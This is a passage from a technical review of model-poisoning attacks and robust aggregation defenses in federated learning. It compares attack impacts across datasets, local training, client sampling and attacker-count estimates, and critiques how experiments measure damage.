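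Zhang and colleagues compared IID data with data in which each client has its own random mix of classes. The table gives attack impacts in points, averaged over the defenses they tested, for clients that take one training step per round. In sign flipping, a malicious client reverses its honest update and rescales it.

| Attack | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
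| Random noise | 38.9 | 27.5 | 22.6 | 20.2 |
| Sign flipping | 45.4 | 51.4 | 16.9 | 18.1 |
| Inner product manipulation | 29.6 | 51.6 | 5.2 | 7.7 |
| Fang and colleagues' Krum attack | 29.3 | 47.8 | 21.4 | 33.9 |
| Min-Max | 9.7 | 66.1 | 7.6 | 13.1 |

Min-Max sets the distance of its malicious updates based on the spread of the honest ones, and its impact increased most on MNIST. The impact of random noise, which doesn't depend on that spread, decreased on both datasets.

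Differences between clients can also weaken an attack if the attacker has to estimate the honest updates. On FEMNIST, the tailored attack on Krum lost nearly all its impact without access to the honest updates, and the DnC defense failed only when the attacker had that access.

### Local training between rounds

In many real systems, clients make several passes over their data before reporting back, which saves communication. Fang and colleagues let clients take between one and ten training steps per round and attacked the median on MNIST with partial knowledge. Error rates fell with more steps, both with and without the attack. With ten steps, the attack still raised the error rate by more than 30 percent, presumably a relative increase, since the same attack adds only 6 percentage points with one step. They explain that longer local training makes the clients' models more accurate and more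 alike, which leaves the attacker less room to manipulate the median.

Zheng and colleagues found a much stronger effect. With five epochs of local training, Min-Max did little damage on Purchase or on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, even when the server used a plain average. They traced this to the size of the malicious update, which has the form $-\epsilon\mu$ when Min-Max uses the inverse unit vector. On Purchase, $\epsilon$ moved between −1 and 2 during training. When they set $\epsilon$ by hand, it had to exceed 2 for the attack to do real harm.

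The arithmetic of a plain average makes this plausible. With 20 percent malicious clients, training stops only at $\epsilon = 4$, the ratio of honest to malicious clients. Zheng and colleagues use this ratio as the default for their own scaling attack. At $\epsilon = 2$, the model still moves in the right direction at 40 percent of the normal speed.

Local training probably keeps $\epsilon$ small by lowering $\rho$, the ratio of the honest updates' spread to the length of their mean. Under independent noise, Min-Max gives $\epsilon \approx \rho - 1$. If a client takes 25 steps in roughly the same direction, the shared part of its update grows 25-fold but the independent noise grows only fivefold, so $\rho$ falls to a fifth of its value. Lasting differences between clients' data do not shrink relative to the mean in this way, because each client keeps moving toward its own best model and the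 differences can grow as fast as the mean.

Zhang and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. They compared one local training step per round with five local epochs. On CIFAR-10, averaged over IID and non-IID data, the impact of Min-Max fell from about 10 points with one step to about 1 with five epochs. On non-IID MNIST data, it fell only from 66 to 56. They conclude that every model-poisoning attack does more damage with one step, but in their own results on IID MNIST data, the impact of *A Little Is Enough* rose from 8 points with one step to 45 with five epochs. An operator therefore cannot rely on longer local training as a defense.

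### Sampling clients

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr repeated their CIFAR-10 experiments with 10 of the 50 clients taking part in each round. The table gives the impact, in points, of their tailored attack with full knowledge.

| Rule | AlexNet, all 50 | AlexNet, 10 sampled | VGG11, all 50 | VGG11, 10 sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 43.6 | 34.0 | 49.1 | 26.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 36.8 | 22.2 | 32.5 | 13.2 |
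| Bulyan | 45.6 | 28.8 | 53.0 | 18.8 |
| AFA | 47.0 | 41.4 | 42.3 | 15.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 45.8 | 14.0 | 37.2 | 8.7 |
| Median | 40.9 | 20.3 | 34.5 | 11.2 |

The proposed explanation is that the attacker can no longer corrupt the model constantly, because some rounds include very few malicious clients. But the average malicious share is still 20 percent, and when two of ten clients are malicious, the attacker can shift the trimmed mean by about $0.38\,\sigma$, almost as much as the $0.42\,\sigma$ possible in a large group. The explanation therefore depends on the model recovering during rounds with few malicious clients.

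About 35 percent of rounds include at most one malicious client. Over 1,200 rounds of training, three such rounds should occur in a row about 50 times. Because only the best model counts in these experiments, one good recovery is enough to make the attack look weak. Fang and colleagues' experiments support the importance of attacking in every round. When they attacked only a random fraction of rounds, the error rate rose with that fraction.

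Sampling clients each round also made partial knowledge hurt the tailored attack more against Krum. On AlexNet, the attack's impact was nearly the same with full and partial knowledge when all clients took part, but with sampling it was 34.0 points with full knowledge and 15.8 with partial knowledge. An attacker who controls two clients in a round may have only two honest updates from which to estimate the rest.

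*Back to the Drawing Board*, by Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and two Google researchers, reports that the number of sampled clients made no noticeable difference to the damage under robust rules. But only 1 percent of clients were malicious, and the rules lost less than one percentage point of accuracy in most settings, so there was little damage for sampling to reduce. Plain averaging became more vulnerable with larger samples because they are more likely to include a malicious client.

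### Misjudging the number of attackers

Most robust rules need an estimate $\hat m$ of $m$. If $\hat m$ is too low, the protection can fail completely. Suppose both malicious clients in the toy round send (−100, −100), but the server uses $\hat m = 1$ and trims only one value from each end. One malicious value per parameter remains, and the server returns about (−19.2, −19.7). With the correct estimate, $\hat m = 2$, it returns (0.90, 0.37).

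Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, proved that a rule built for $\hat m$ malicious clients can have an unlimited error when there are more. They also showed that guessing too high has a cost. If $\hat m \ge m$, the rule's robustness coefficient, which compares its squared error with the spread of the honest updates, is at least

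$$\frac{\hat m}{n - m - \hat m} .$$

The formula generalizes the earlier example of clients that send 0 or 1. If $\hat m$ clients send 1, the rule has to return 0, but the honest mean is $\hat m/(n-m)$ if the $m$ malicious clients are among those that sent 0. The bound is the square of this error divided by the variance of the honest values.

For 100 clients, the square root of the bound gives the following minimum worst-case errors, expressed as multiples of the honest updates' typical distance from their mean.

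| Server's estimate | 5 malicious clients | 20 malicious clients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | unlimited |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 49 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

Chen and colleagues found a rule that comes within a constant factor of the bound. It replaces each update with the average of its $n - \hat m$ nearest neighbors and then applies Krum. They prove that the finished model's error depends on $\hat m in the same way. But the constant in their upper bound on the coefficient is 84, so the theorem gives little information about exactly how much a given overestimate increases the error.

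In Fang and colleagues' experiment with the trimmed mean, trimming more values than necessary weakened their attack. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' seemingly opposite result, which concerns the worst possible honest data, such as two separate groups of clients, but extra trimming can help when honest values are roughly bell-shaped.

Sampling makes it harder for the server to estimate how many malicious clients a round will include. If a server draws 50 clients from a large population in which 20 percent are malicious, it gets 10 malicious ones on average. But it has to plan for 19 if the actual number is to exceed its estimate in fewer than one round in a thousand. The trimmed mean then drops the 19 highest and 19 lowest values and averages only the remaining 12. Bulyan's guarantee no longer applies, because it covers at most 11 malicious clients out of 50.

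### The objection from production systems

The strongest objection to this research is that nobody could control 20 percent of a large system. *Back to the Drawing Board* gives the example of Google's Gboard keyboard, which has about a billion installations, so controlling 25 percent would mean controlling 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and break into them, rent a botnet, or compromise a popular app, and then keep the malicious code working as the training software changes. The paper therefore considers at most 0.01 percent realistic for model poisoning and 0.1 percent for data poisoning, which requires less access to the phone. At these shares, no attack reduced a robust rule's accuracy by more than about 1 point. Even with 0.1 percent malicious clients and 5,000 rounds of model poisoning, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost no accuracy. Shortening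 overly long updates kept the loss below 5 points and needs far less computation.

This argument is convincing for a large phone app that can verify its clients, but the researchers explicitly assume that the operator can keep out fake accounts. Fang and colleagues had already argued that an attacker could register many fake devices instead of breaking into real ones. The argument is also weaker for small groups of institutions, where one compromised member out of 20 is 5 percent. The researchers consider this unlikely because banks and hospitals have contracts and professional security staff, but they did not test model poisoning in that setting. Their least well-supported claim is that even plain averaging is highly robust. With 0.01 percent of 34,000 clients malicious and 50 sampled per round, a malicious client takes part in about two of 500 rounds. The researchers acknowledge that its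 first enormous update ends all useful learning, but they report the best accuracy from any round, which can come from before the attack. For this test on FEMNIST, they also report a loss of 10 points in the introduction but about 2 in the results.

### How experimenters measure damage

The choice between the best and the last model also affects other results, to varying degrees. For the neural network on MNIST under the median, keeping the best model removed most of the damage from Fang and colleagues' partial-knowledge attack, but when the attacker had full knowledge, the error rate was 32 percent with either model. Keeping the best model therefore makes the server safer only if training produces a good model at some point despite the attack and the server has data to identify it.

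Attack impact also leaves out any accuracy a rule loses without an attack, because it compares two runs with the same rule. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data spread over 1,000 clients, *Back to the Drawing Board* reports no-attack accuracies of 86.6 percent for plain averaging and the trimmed mean, 84.2 percent for the median and 46.9 percent for Krum. Switching from averaging to Krum would therefore lower accuracy by about 40 points even without an attack, so a low attack impact on Krum in this setting would not mean that the model was accurate.

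Small differences between attacks are often unreliable. Fang and colleagues averaged 50 runs and found very little variation, but Shejwalkar and Houmansadr averaged only three, each with new random settings. In their AlexNet experiments, Min-Max did 3.9 points more damage under Multi-Krum with partial knowledge than with full knowledge, so gaps of that size between attacks may be chance. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr suggest more runs and fixed random seeds.

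These results are limited evidence about deployed systems because real federated datasets are proprietary, so researchers mostly use small images and shopping records. Fang and colleagues found that their attacks usually did the most damage on tissue images with 4,096 input values and the least on medical records with 30. But the models and the number of classes also differed, so we cannot conclude from the experiment that the number of inputs was the cause.

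Zheng and colleagues assume that the attacker sees every honest update. They justify this by arguing that clients might send updates unencrypted or share one secret key, and that separate keys for many clients are hard to manage. An operator can remove this advantage with ordinary encrypted connections, so results for attackers with partial knowledge better indicate the damage to expect in a well-run system.

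### Comparisons under common settings

Raj and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that methods are hard to compare because researchers use different datasets, data splits, attack settings and metrics. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 benchmark addresses this by testing 2,040 combinations of attack, defense, dataset, training method and data distribution, with all clients taking part in every round. The table shows average accuracy in percent under the eight model-poisoning attacks, across one-step and longer local training and both IID and non-IID data. Norm clipping shortens updates that exceed a fixed length.

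| Rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4 | 57.2 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 |
| Bulyan | 56.4 | 63.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 |
| Centered clipping | 66.8 | 61.9 |
| Norm clipping | 77.9 | 65.4 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 |

On MNIST, plain averaging had a better mean result over eight attacks than Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean, probably because it dilutes malicious updates that resemble honest ones. But that mean is a poor measure of security, since a real attacker would pick the attack that does the most damage to the rule in use, such as an enormous update against plain averaging.

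FLTrust's lead depends on the trusted data it receives, which in this benchmark come from the same distribution as the clients' data. It was the only defense that remained accurate on non-IID data. With one training step per round on MNIST, the change from IID to non-IID data cut average accuracy from 95.4 to 88.3 percent for FLTrust, from 95.1 to 66.1 percent for DnC, and from 91.9 to 52.3 percent for the median.
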